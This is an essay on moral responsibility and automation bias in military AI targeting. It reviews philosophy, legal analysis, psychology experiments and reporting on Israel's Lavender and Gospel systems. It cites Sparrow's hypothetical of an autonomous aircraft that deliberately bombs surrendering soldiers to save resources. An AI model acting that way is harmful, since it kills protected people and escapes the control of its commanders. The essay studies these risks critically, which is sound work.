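Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), started from the ordinary idea that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives. A machine's manual normally passes control from the manufacturer to the operator. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible because candles are not supposed to explode.

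Matthias thought that learning machines upset this arrangement. He imagined a Mars rover that, after landing, records which kinds of ground are easy to cross and steers by those records. One day those records lead it into a hole, though the operator gave no such command and the programmer wrote a sound program. Better programming would not remove all such errors, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias concluded that in a growning number of cases nobody has enough control over a machine to deserve the blame for what it does.

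Adding a supervisor does not always close this gap. Matthias pointed out that people cannot supervise a machine that has information they lack or acts too fast for them to follow. The Patriot crew that had about a minute to question a label was in a similar position, although its machine did not learn.

In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) applied a similar argument to war. In his example, an AI-controlled aircraft deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A person who did this would face a war crimes charge. But the programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong people, and the more it learns on its own, the less they can predict what it will do. The commanding officer sent the aircraft but did not control its choice. Punishing the machine makes no sense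 unless it can suffer. Sparrow compares the weapon to a child soldier, who acts too independently for a commander to control but is too young to bear the responsibility.

Sparrow thinks that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. In his view, enemies are owed that much respect, and their relatives are owed an explanation. He concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unethical.

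Sparrow had in mind future weapons that act on something like their own beliefs and values. He accepted that existing weapons are more like artillery, where the officer who orders the shot also takes on the risk that a shell will go astray. He also thought that requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem of responsibility for a while, though he expected faster combat to push armies into dropping the requirement. But decision aids still raise a version of the problem. If a fighter pilot has to rely on a display that wrongly marks an aircraft as hostile, Sparrow doubts that we can hold the pilot responsible for the result.

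Other writers deny that there is a gap. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle. The Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) holds that near-future machines can malfunction but cannot commit war crimes, because people set their goals. It places responsibility on the whole system, including the people in it. On this view, a wrongful strike is like a bridge collapse, after which investigators ask who designed, tested and approved the bridge.

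Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that someone could accept responsibility in advance, as a condition of holding a prestigious office. The victims' relatives would then have someone to blame. But the office holder would be answering for a death that nobody had judged to be justified, so the arrangement restores only the accountability part of moral agency.

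Matthias's argument allows for more responsibility than his conclusion suggests. He notes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning machine without proper warnings. Similarly, a commander who could not have predicted a particular error may still know that a weapon makes many errors in crowded streets, and can be held responsible for using it there. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, points out that people shape these systems at every stage from research to retirement. More people might therefore be responsible for an error, although each person's share may be hard to establish. The responsibility gap is thus probably narrower than Sparrow thought, and limited to errors that nobody had reason to expect from a well-tested weapon.

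### What a court could punish

*Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* (Antonio Coco, 2023) shows that a common reply to Matthias and Sparrow, that soldiers and commanders remain answerable in law, is less reassuring than it sounds.

He imagines a drone that identifies a civilian car as a military vehicle. The operator authorises the attack or, if the drone is a supervised weapon, does not stop it. If the operator knows that the car is civilian and lets the attack go ahead, he has probably committed a war crime. If he believes the drone's identification, whether he has committed one depends on the state of mind that the law requires.

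| What the prosecution must prove | Operator who never suspected an error | Operator who saw that the machine might be wrong and went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Intent and knowledge (International Criminal Court) | Probably not guilty | Probably not guilty |
| Recklessness (the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia) | Probably not guilty | Possibly guilty |
| Negligence (a standard that countries could adopt) | Possibly guilty, if a reasonable operator would have suspected one | Possibly guilty |

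At the International Criminal Court, an operator's honest mistake can be a defence even if it was unreasonable, although judges may doubt that a very unreasonable mistake was honest. Under the recklessness standard, an operator who looked at the raw data and had a doubt is in more legal danger than one who never looked. Some lawyers would treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but Coco notes that no case at the court has endorsed this reading, and the prosecution might still have to prove intent.

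Commanders may also escape criminal liability. Under the usual rule, they are responsible for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, but most lawyers think a subordinate must be a human being. If the human operator lacked the required intent, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for. Coco suggests that lawmakers consider a negligence standard, or liability without proof of fault, with lighter sentences than for deliberate crimes.

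Armies can discipline people without a criminal conviction, as the reprimand recommended after the F/A-18 shootdown shows. Somebody therefore remains answerable, even though a criminal court would have difficulty convicting anyone in an ordinary case of over-reliance.

### The moral buffer

In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), Mary Cummings was more concerned with whether operators feel responsible than with whether others may blame them. She argued that a computer interface can become a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves from their actions. An operator might think of a strike as accepting a recommendation on a screen rather than killing someone.

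Distance is part of this buffer. Cummings mentions missiles that can hit a target more than 1,000 miles away. She also cites Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were painful electric shocks. About 35% of participants refused to continue when the victim was in another room, compared with 70% when he was close by.

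Responsibility tends to spread out when people work in groups. Cummings thought the computer might become another member of the group, and an operator could then leave some of the responsibility to it, especially if the interface looked like a legitimate authority.

Distance explains little about deference to machines, since artillery crews killed people they could not see long before decision aids existed. A drone operator may even see more of the victim on video than a gunner would. Cummings's point about authority is more relevant, but Milgram's participants were obeying a man who insisted that they go on, which software that ranks targets does not do. She ran no experiment and wrote that the question deserved much more research.

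### Experiments on the sense of agency

Psychologists have since tested parts of Cummings's idea by studying the sense of agency, the feeling that one is causing and controlling events. People often report what they think they ought to feel, so researchers also measure it indirectly. People usually judge the interval between a voluntary action and its effect to be shorter than it was. If they judge it to be longer in one condition than in others, researchers take this as a sign of a weaker sense of agency.

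Bruno Berberian and colleagues used this measure in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012). Participants supervised a simulated aircraft and avoided conflicts with other traffic, while the researchers varied how much of the task the computer did, from very little to all of it. With more automation, participants judged the intervals to be longer and said they felt less in control.

This fits the idea of a moral buffer, but it doesn't show that participants were deceiving themselves, because they felt less in control when they actually had less. The task also involved no victim or moral decision, so it was very different from combat.

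In another simulation, 274 people monitored an autonomous drone through ten critical situations. Depending on the group, an AI system left them six, four, two or one possible actions. Participants with a single option felt less morally responsible if the drone crashed, but they did not hold the AI or its developer any more responsible. This task is closer to supervising a weapon, although the harm at stake was a crashed drone rather than a death. The result suggests that people may feel least responsible when the machine leaves them no alternative. An operator who can reject a recommendation has at least two options, unless time pressure or orders make rejection unrealistic.

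Emilie Caspar and colleagues studied deference to people rather than machines in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency and outcome processing* (2020). Participants could give another person a real, mildly painful shock in exchange for a small payment. They chose freely in some trials and followed the experimenter's orders in others. Civilians had a weaker sense of agency when following orders. Junior officer cadets and privates had a weaker sense of agency even when they chose freely. Senior cadets, who had trained for years to take responsibility as officers, did not show the same reduction.

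This experiment used soldiers and caused real pain, which makes it more relevant to combat than a flight simulation. But the victim had consented, nobody was in danger, and no machine gave advice. The researchers compared different groups instead of following the same people through training, so the senior cadets may have differed from the others to begin with. If training did cause the difference, military life does not have to weaken the sense of agency.

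The largest of these projects, *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025) by Nils Köbis and colleagues, measured behaviour in 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people earned more by reporting higher die rolls. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. About 75% were honest when they had to give a machine explicit rules for what to report. When they could instead set the machine a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, 12% to 16% were honest.

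Apparently people cheat more readily if they don't have to spell out the dishonest act. A commander who sets how confident software must be before it lists someone as a target is in a similar position, since he can raise the number of targets without naming anyone. But the participants in this research were giving instructions to a machine, not accepting its recommendations, so the result applies more to commanders who set up a weapon than to operators who supervise one. They were also cheating for small sums. Soldiers deciding whether to kill may be much more careful, or may feel a stronger need to avoid responsibility.

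### Moral skill without practice

The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2013) argues in *The Future of Military Virtue* that soldiers' moral judgment may weaken over years of working with machines. Following Aristotle, she thinks people acquire virtues through practice. Someone becomes honest by telling the truth repeatedly, at first with guidance, until she knows what honesty requires in an awkward situation. Soldiers likewise need practice in deciding when and how to use force, and if machines make those decisions, soldiers may lose the skill or never acquire it. Vallor calls this moral deskilling and thinks it remains a risk even when a person supervises the weapon.

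Bainbridge had described the same decline in skill among plant operators who rarely controlled the plant. Suppose a unit has 200 doubtful targets a year and software settles 190 of them. The soldiers must judge the other ten, which are probably the hardest, with a twentieth of the practice they would have had without the software. In *Armed Robots and Military Virtue*, Vallor argues that robots could damage military virtue even if they reduced casualties.

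In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, Vallor (2014) calls deskilling "an empirical question" and offers no measurements of it in soldiers. She accepts that technology could also improve moral skills, and acknowledges that computers have freed many workers from filing and copying for more demanding tasks. A targeting cell freed from data entry might improve its moral skills in this way, but only if its commander did not use the time saved to process more targets.

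Güneysu (2026), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, makes an argument similar to Vallor's, predicting that soldiers will slacken and military ethics will decline over a long period.

Sigurd Hovd, in *Tools of war and virtue* (2023), disagrees with Vallor about how technology causes ethical deskilling. He thinks it is more likely to do so by changing what military institutions can do than by stopping individuals from developing the right character. The history of Patriot partly supports him, since the crews' lack of skill resulted in part from the Army's decisions about training and staffing. But the two explanations are compatible, because an institution that cuts training also leaves its soldiers with less practice.

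Less involvement in killing might also be good for soldiers. *A Taste of Armageddon* examines the argument that autonomous weapons could reduce moral injury, the psychological harm that people can suffer after acting against their values. That would be a real benefit, because soldiers have suffered badly from moral injury. Yet the discomfort that injures some soldiers may also make others hesitate before a doubtful attack, so removing it could leave civilians less protected.

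### Blame for the nearest operator

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) found that after accidents with automated systems, people tend to blame the nearest human operators, who had only limited knowledge and control. She calls their position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the machine and the people further away who designed or managed it.

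Sparrow feared that nobody could fairly be blamed, and Elish describes somebody being blamed unfairly, so they could both be right about the same accident. The reprimand recommended after the F/A-18 shootdown fits Elish's idea, because the tactical director had less control over Patriot's faults than the Army did. The Vincennes case fits it less well, because the crew neglected correct data, so blaming them was not simply a way to protect Aegis.

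Using a machine can also protect a person from blame. Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist, writes for the Modern War Institute that commanders who follow their own judgment and are wrong may look negligent, while those who follow an AI recommendation can say they used the most advanced tool available. He calls this "passing the buck". People can defer for this reason even when they doubt the tool. In a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many did not think software for predicting reoffending was particularly reliable, but preferred to use it because it reduced the professional risk of their decisions.

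Hay and Elish therefore make different predictions about whether deferring to a machine is safe for a soldier's career. The answer probably depends on who investigates. A superior who ordered the unit to use the software has reason to accept deference to it as an excuse, whereas a public inquiry after a notorious strike may single out the person who pressed the button. Either way, soldiers have a reason to think about blame instead of the target. Hay says the Army doesn't yet know how automation bias will affect units under the stress of combat.

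### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish weak automation bias, in which people follow a machine's wrong advice without looking at the evidence against it, from strong automation bias, in which they look at the evidence and follow the advice anyway. An air defence operator shows the weak form if she accepts a wrong "hostile" label without checking the contact's altitude. She shows the strong form if she sees that the contact is climbing like an airliner and still accepts the label because the machine is usually right.

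They regard weak bias as much like complacency, and in serious cases as negligence, because the operator should have checked and did not. They exclude people who could not reasonably have checked because they had too much work or too little time. In those cases, whoever set the conditions is at fault.

Experts sometimes show strong bias, even though few people knowingly follow advice they think is wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in a sample, first alone and then with AI. In 67 of 560 cases, the experts gave up their own assessment for a contradictory recommendation. This improved the estimate 29 times and made it worse 38 times. Time pressure did not make them follow bad advice more often, but the resulting errors were larger.

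Klingbeil and colleagues studied a game in which players used another player's record to judge whether to cooperate with him. Among those who concluded that he was very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% cooperated when advised to by what was supposedly an AI. The same advice had no significant effect when it supposedly came from a human expert.

Neither experiment closely resembles a decision to kill, and neither proves that people knew the machine was wrong. The pathologists may have been unsure of their first estimates. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that people can trust a machine too much whether or not they are confident in their own judgment. They describe a loan officer who thinks an applicant is creditworthy but isn't sure. He knows the software has little data on applicants with irregular incomes like this one's, but he accepts its warning because it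 has generally been right. His lack of confidence does not excuse him, because he has a specific reason to doubt the software in this case.

Jovchevski and colleagues object to strong bias mainly because of what it does to moral agency. An army keeps a person in the decision so that someone will consider whether this attack on these people is justified. A soldier who must answer for the attack should be able to give reasons, such as what the people were doing, what they were carrying and who else was nearby. If she says only that the machine has a good record, she has explained why she trusted it but hasn't justified killing those people. She has authorised the attack without taking ownership of the decision. Jovchevski and colleagues even consider a wrongful death caused in this way more troubling than the same death caused by a fully autonomous weapon, because the person was there to exercise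 judgment and gave it up.

This objection concerns how a soldier decides, so it seems to apply even when the machine is right. If two soldiers ignore the same warning sign for the same reason and only one target turns out to be a militant, both have failed to judge the attack. Jovchevski and colleagues do not draw that conclusion. They count only the 38 harmful changes in the pathology experiment as bias, and they accept that deferring to a machine can be rational if it is much better at a task that people cannot check. They propose design changes that prompt people to reflect before accepting advice, but only for decisions that leave enough time.

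### When deferring is the responsible choice

Soldiers have always had to defer to orders, experts and instruments. Ray Ramos (2026) describes in *We Shot the Wrong People* how he led a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He trusted them and authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

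Ramos's account shows that relying on others does not have to end moral agency, and that a decision made without AI can also go badly wrong when every source agrees. He thinks AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions, though he opposes letting it make the final decision in close combat. People have one useful difference from decision aids, which is that an officer can ask a sniper what he saw and how sure he is. Some software can also show its evidence, but with either source the operator has to ask in order to benefit.

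Relying on a better judge can even be a moral duty. In the earlier example of the thousand radar contacts, an operator who could not tell the machine's good advice from its bad did best by always following it. She could give a good reason for deferring, since insisting on her own judgment for the sake of her moral agency would kill more innocent people.

That reason becomes weaker once the operator has evidence about the particular case. Suppose 95% of the vehicles a machine labels hostile are hostile, so the odds are 19 to 1. Suppose she then sees children's bicycles on the roof of one, and this is ten times as likely on a family's car as on a militant's. If the machine has not already taken the bicycles into account, the odds fall to 19 to 10, and the chance that the car belongs to a family rises from 5% to about 34%. The machine is still more likely to be right than wrong, but if she approves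 the strike because it is right 95% of the time, she is treating a roughly one-in-three chance of killing a family as a one-in-twenty chance. She is responsible for noticing the bicycles and deciding whether that risk is acceptable, which she cannot determine from the machine's record.

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued since the 2000s that machines could behave better in war than soldiers do. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until the target's identity is more certain. It feels no fear or anger, and it could report violations by the soldiers around it. Arkin cited a US Army survey from the Iraq war in which about 10% of soldiers and marines said they had mistreated civilians. He proposed software called an ethical governor, which would block attacks that broke the laws of war.

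In a later paper, *Robots and respect*, Sparrow concedes that the common criticisms do not show that autonomous weapons are inherently unable to tell legitimate targets from others, and that using them in limited roles might be ethical. He still thinks using them against insurgents, or against infantry in cities, is unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future.

Arkin's governor would be attractive as a machine that can only block attacks, because a soldier would still have to decide to fire. But if it reliably stopped unlawful attacks for months, soldiers might come to rely on it too much and take any attack it didn't block to be lawful. An unlawful attack that it missed would then go ahead without anyone having judged its legality.

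## 2022 to 2026: experiments on AI advice about targets

The arguments about moral agency depend on the assumption that soldiers will defer to machines. Since 2022, researchers have tested this by giving people advice about a possible target, often from a simulated AI system, and recording whether they followed it. Most of the experiments concern decision aids, and the results conflict. Civilians usually gave in to a robot whose advice was random, while cadets and soldiers mostly gave an AI's advice no more weight than a human analyst's, and sometimes less.

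### A little knowledge of AI

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft. They had seven or ten seconds for each, and some features were partly or fully hidden.

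After most of these judgments, participants received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers described the source as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested. They decided at random whether the advice would be right, regardless of the description. In one of the nine conditions, participants got no advice.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people's reliance on AI to depend on how much they know about it. People who know nothing about AI would distrust it. People who know a little would rely on it too much, because they feel they understand it but don't know its limits. People who know a lot would fall in between, relying on it about as much as they should. This pattern resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

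The researchers scored participants on their AI knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the lowest scores, 25% for those near the middle, and 16% for those with the highest.

The shape of the curve fits the theory, but these figures include switches after both right and wrong advice, so they do not show how much of the switching was over-reliance. Under the theory, the best-informed people should also have fallen between the other two groups, but they switched least. They were well calibrated if they mostly rejected wrong advice, but may have been the most averse to AI if they rejected right advice too. The result for this group is also uncertain because only 25 participants answered both AI knowledge questions correctly.

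Participants also got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who does little better than guessing has good reason to follow a source they have been told is well tested.

### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. To look for automation bias, they used only the five easier aircraft, which participants could check against a guide.

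| Easier aircraft with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials, with right or wrong advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Trials in which people switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated share of wrong-advice trials, adjusted for individual differences | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last two rows differ mainly because they have different denominators. The raw percentages divide the errors by all the trials with AI advice, including the roughly half in which the advice was right and could not have caused this error. Dividing by half the trials gives about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, very close to the adjusted estimates, which come from a statistical model of 870 trials in which the advice was wrong. The adjusted estimates are the better guide to what people do when a machine's advice is wrong. On either measure, cadets followed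 wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets failed to take correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. They call this algorithm aversion and conclude that it was much more common than automation bias in both groups. But these percentages, like the raw error rates, are shares of all trials, not only those with correct advice. If about 258 of the cadets' 516 trials had correct advice, the 229 failures are nearly 90% of those trials. Cadets are unlikely to have rejected good advice that often. The study counted people as following advice only if they switched to it, so the failures probably include many trials in which a cadet had already given the right answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

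Whether a source was described as well tested affected cadets more than whether it was human or AI. Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the source was described as extensively tested, and 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. The rates for AI and human advice, 6.5% and 6.1%, did not differ significantly. The comparison group from the public barely responded to either distinction.

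Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' behaviour as a sign of calibrated trust. The cadets responded sensibly to the description they were given, although it didn't include the accuracy of the advice in the experiment. Their behaviour also means that a good reputation was enough to make them defer more, as Hawley thought had happened with Patriot.

The two groups differed in ways besides military education. The public took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and AI tools became much more common in that time. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap matters little because identifying an aircraft does not require knowledge of AI. They also doubt that the average person's understanding of AI has changed much. The cadets were also all at an American academy, while the public came from nine countries, and the statistical model did not adjust for country.

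Cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice aircraft right compared with 52% for the public, so they had more reason to trust themselves. Being a cadet still made a difference after the model adjusted for practice scores. Neither practice scores nor background in AI significantly predicted errors in that model, so the curve that Horowitz and Kahn found does not readily explain the cadets' advantage. Kahn and colleagues suspect that training explains it, but their study cannot show this.

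### Random advice from a robot

People deferred to the machine far more often in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), which reported one experiment with 135 people in a laboratory and another with 423 people online. Participants saw eight greyscale pictures for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

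Each person did this 12 times. The robot disagreed with them in half the trials, regardless of who was right.

| When the robot disagreed | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| People reversed their identification | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| People reversed the decision to fire or withdraw that their first identification implied | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy, compared with first answers | 53.8%, down from 72.1% | 41.3%, down from 65.0% |

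Participants over-relied on the robot, since they would have done better by ignoring it. It is less clear that they should have known this. The robot had said that it could make mistakes, but nobody told participants whether its answers were right. Its frequent disagreement was also weak evidence of unreliability, because even a perfect robot would disagree half the time with someone who was only guessing. People who reversed their answers had been less confident in them than people who kept theirs, and in the online experiment participants rated the robot as more capable than themselves.

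A humanlike appearance was not the main reason for the deference. A projected robot influenced people about as much as one in the room. Online, people reversed 67.9% of their identifications when a humanoid robot disagreed and 65.1% when a plain machine disagreed through a text box, which is more like a soldier's decision aid.

These rates are much higher than those in the aircraft experiment, again partly because the denominators differ. Holbrook and colleagues count reversals only when the robot disagreed. The aircraft figures include trials in which a person's first answer was already wrong and matched the wrong advice. If people identified the easier aircraft as accurately as they had during practice, the public gave in to about 35% of wrong recommendations that contradicted their first answer, and cadets to about 11%.

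Much of the remaining difference may come from how easily people could check the advice. Participants in the aircraft experiment could look at the wings again, whereas those in Holbrook and colleagues' experiment had only a fading memory of a symbol. Operators identifying military targets also often cannot recover the evidence they would need to prove the machine wrong, although Holbrook and colleagues did not intend their task to resemble that work.

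### Tests with Australian cadets and Israeli soldiers

When trainee officers could see the target for themselves, AI labels appeared to make no difference. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainees at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024 for *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds while controlling a simulated remote weapon with a mouse. In each clip, a stranger approached or walked past friendly soldiers, carrying a gun or something harmless such as a camera or phone. The trainees were allowed to shoot only if they had positively identified hostile intent.

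Some clips had labels like those that image-recognition software produces, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on whether the trainees made the right decision. In one set of clips, the trainees were much more likely to make a mistake if the stranger held a camera instead of a rifle. Correct labels could have prevented some of these mistakes, but there was no sign that they did.

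This result counts against the assumption that people defer to whatever a machine displays. But the researchers had told the trainees that the labels could be wrong, and Dobos and colleagues think this warning may have led some of them to ignore the labels. The experiment also had only 81 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect.

The largest study of military personnel is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. They built a detailed replica of a decision aid used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced by the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*. Shereshevsky (2026) writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human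 intelligence officers than when it came from the machine. The gap was especially clear when many civilians might be harmed, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

Shereshevsky and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias among military personnel deciding whether to approve a strike. This finding challenges legal scholars who assume that people will approve a machine's targets without scrutiny.

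But the comparison shows which source people preferred, not how carefully they examined either one. If officers hypothetically approved 90% of human recommendations and 80% of AI recommendations without looking at the evidence, they would prefer the human source but still be over-relying on the machine. Whether participants were wrong to be more cautious about AI depends on how accurate it was compared with the human analysts. Adding detail helps if it lets officers tell good targets from bad ones, but a higher approval rate does not prove that it did. Shereshevsky himself says that a single study with clear limitations calls for caution.

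### What senior officers say they trust

Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College has studied officers' attitudes to AI rather than their response to its advice. In *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), he surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most were between 36 and 55, and many had decades of service. They read nine descriptions of a new AI technology in a large war and rated their trust in each. Lushenko varied nine features of the descriptions at random, including the technology's purpose, its precision, how much control people kept and how many civilians died. This let him estimate how much each affected trust.

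On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' average trust was 0.70 for the most precise technology, 0.62 for the middle level and 0.59 for the least precise. They trusted AI more for gathering intelligence than for strikes, more when people kept some control, and more when international rules governed its use. Lushenko concludes that these results contradict claims that soldiers uncritically defer to machines.

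The survey shows that officers distinguish between machines when they have time to read a description, but not how they would respond to a particular recommendation. In earlier experiments, people's opinions of a machine poorly predicted how much they relied on it. An earlier survey of cadets by Lushenko and Robert Sparrow has a similar limit. Kahn and colleagues describe those cadets as trusting AI in theory but holding conservative views about its use and oversight.

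Lushenko's summaries differ in emphasis. In *Trust but verify* (2024), he reported that service members questioned the merits of working in teams with machines. In the later paper, however, even the least precise technology scored above the middle of the scale, so officers can evidently have reservations about AI and still trust it more than they distrust it.

### A described record and an experienced one

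None of these experiments gave soldiers a long run of good results from a machine, so they do not test whether success gradually leads to deference.

| Study | Participants | What they knew about the machine's record |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults in nine countries | A sentence about how much testing it had undergone |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 West Point cadets | The same sentence |
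| Holbrook and colleagues | 558 people in a laboratory or online | That it could make mistakes |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 Australian trainee officers | That its labels could be wrong |
| Lushenko | Officers at two war colleges | A stated level of precision |

The Israeli experiments compared sources of information and varied how much detail participants received. They did not follow people through months of work with a system that kept being right.

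In the aircraft experiments, each person received only four or five AI recommendations on average, about half of them wrong. The feedback came in the practice rounds, before any advice appeared. Randomising the advice also kept the AI from building up a good record.

Reading about a machine's good record may affect people differently from experiencing it. A soldier who has read that a machine is wrong in 1% of cases knows to expect errors, but one who has only worked with it may not have seen any yet and may start to act as if it never makes them. In the earlier combat identification test, people who knew an aid's reliability adjusted to it better than people who had to learn it from experience.

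People who are sceptical of a system at first may therefore still defer to it later. The Israeli personnel may have been wary of the replica because they did not yet have reason to trust it. After a year of apparently good targets, they could become less wary, or they could learn where the system fails. After a year of visible mistakes, they could reject it. These experiments cannot show which outcome is most likely.

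*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes experiments in which people sorted factory items as faulty or sound with a machine's help. After each decision, they learned whether the item was faulty. Experiments of this kind have shown that people are more willing to trust a more accurate machine. Soldiers who approve strikes seldom get such quick and certain feedback.

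Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, used a design better suited to studying how soldiers come to defer to machines. Their 110 participants imagined leaving a pet with a feeding robot during a four-week safari. The researchers took repeated measurements and compared the effects of people's own experience with those of a demonstration and of other people's reports. Research on military advice has mostly not examined change over time. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, notes that most earlier work on machines' moral influence covered only short interactions.

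A direct test of whether experience of a machine's success makes soldiers defer to it could take about an hour. One group would judge 180 targets, at 20 seconds each, with correct advice and feedback, then receive a wrong recommendation that a glance at the evidence would expose. A second group would receive the same wrong recommendation after five targets, and a third after five targets and a written account of the machine's excellent record. If the first group checked less and followed the error more often than the second, experience of success would be a likely cause, although fatigue and boredom would need separate controls. Comparing the first and third groups would show whether experiencing a good record affects soldiers differently from reading about one.

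## 2023 to 2025: Israel's target lists in Gaza

Israeli intelligence officers say that in late 2023 their army tested a program that marked suspected militants in Gaza, found it right about nine times in ten, and then largely stopped checking its results. Almost all the detail comes from officers who spoke anonymously, and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny the most important parts.

### Lavender and Gospel

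Lavender rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Human Rights Watch (2024) inferred how it probably works from press reports, a book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, and a 2023 talk by the unit's head of AI. Engineers train such a program on records of people the army already suspects and of many people whose status is unknown. The program finds features that the suspects share, then scores everyone else by how closely they match. Examples in the commander's book include being in a chat group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. Those features may be less informative in wartime, when civilians also flee their homes and lose or lend their phones.

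Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other sites as targets, including tunnels, rocket launchers and the family homes of suspected militants. *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation republished by the NZ Herald, cites a former chief of staff, Aviv Kohavi, as saying that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza, while the machine generated 100 a day. A third program, Where's Daddy?, tracked the phones of people already marked and alerted officers when they entered a home.

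All three are decision aids because a person still had to approve a target before an attack. According to Dwoskin, the earlier rules required an analyst to confirm a target with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate it.

### How the review shrank to 20 seconds

Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, interviewed six intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war. The article appeared in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and the AI Incident Database also carries it. The officers described these steps:

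1. In earlier wars, the army bombed only senior commanders in their homes, after an officer had cross-checked the evidence on each. After Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel on October 7, 2023, the army extended this to every member of Hamas's military wing. It had not routinely tracked the junior ones.
2. Officers at first used Lavender only as an extra source of information.
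3. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked. They found that it had identified a link to Hamas correctly in 90% of cases.
4. The army then gave officers broad approval to use Lavender's lists. It essentially told them to treat a marking as an order, without having to look at the raw intelligence or the machine's reasons.
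5. For a junior suspect, an officer checked only that the target was a man, usually by listening to his voice. One officer, whom Abraham calls B., said this took him about 20 seconds and that he did dozens a day. A separate assessment of likely civilian deaths followed.

B.'s explanation closely resembles psychologists' laboratory findings. "At first, we did checks," he said, but officers came to rely on the system after seeing that it was usually right. He said the machine "has proven itself" and that he trusted it more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

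The last remaining check could catch very few errors. It rested on the assumption that the armed wings had no women, so a woman's voice meant that Lavender had probably made a mistake. If Lavender marked the wrong man, the procedure would not reveal it. B. said most of Lavender's errors were of this kind, such as when a militant had given his phone to a son or an older brother.

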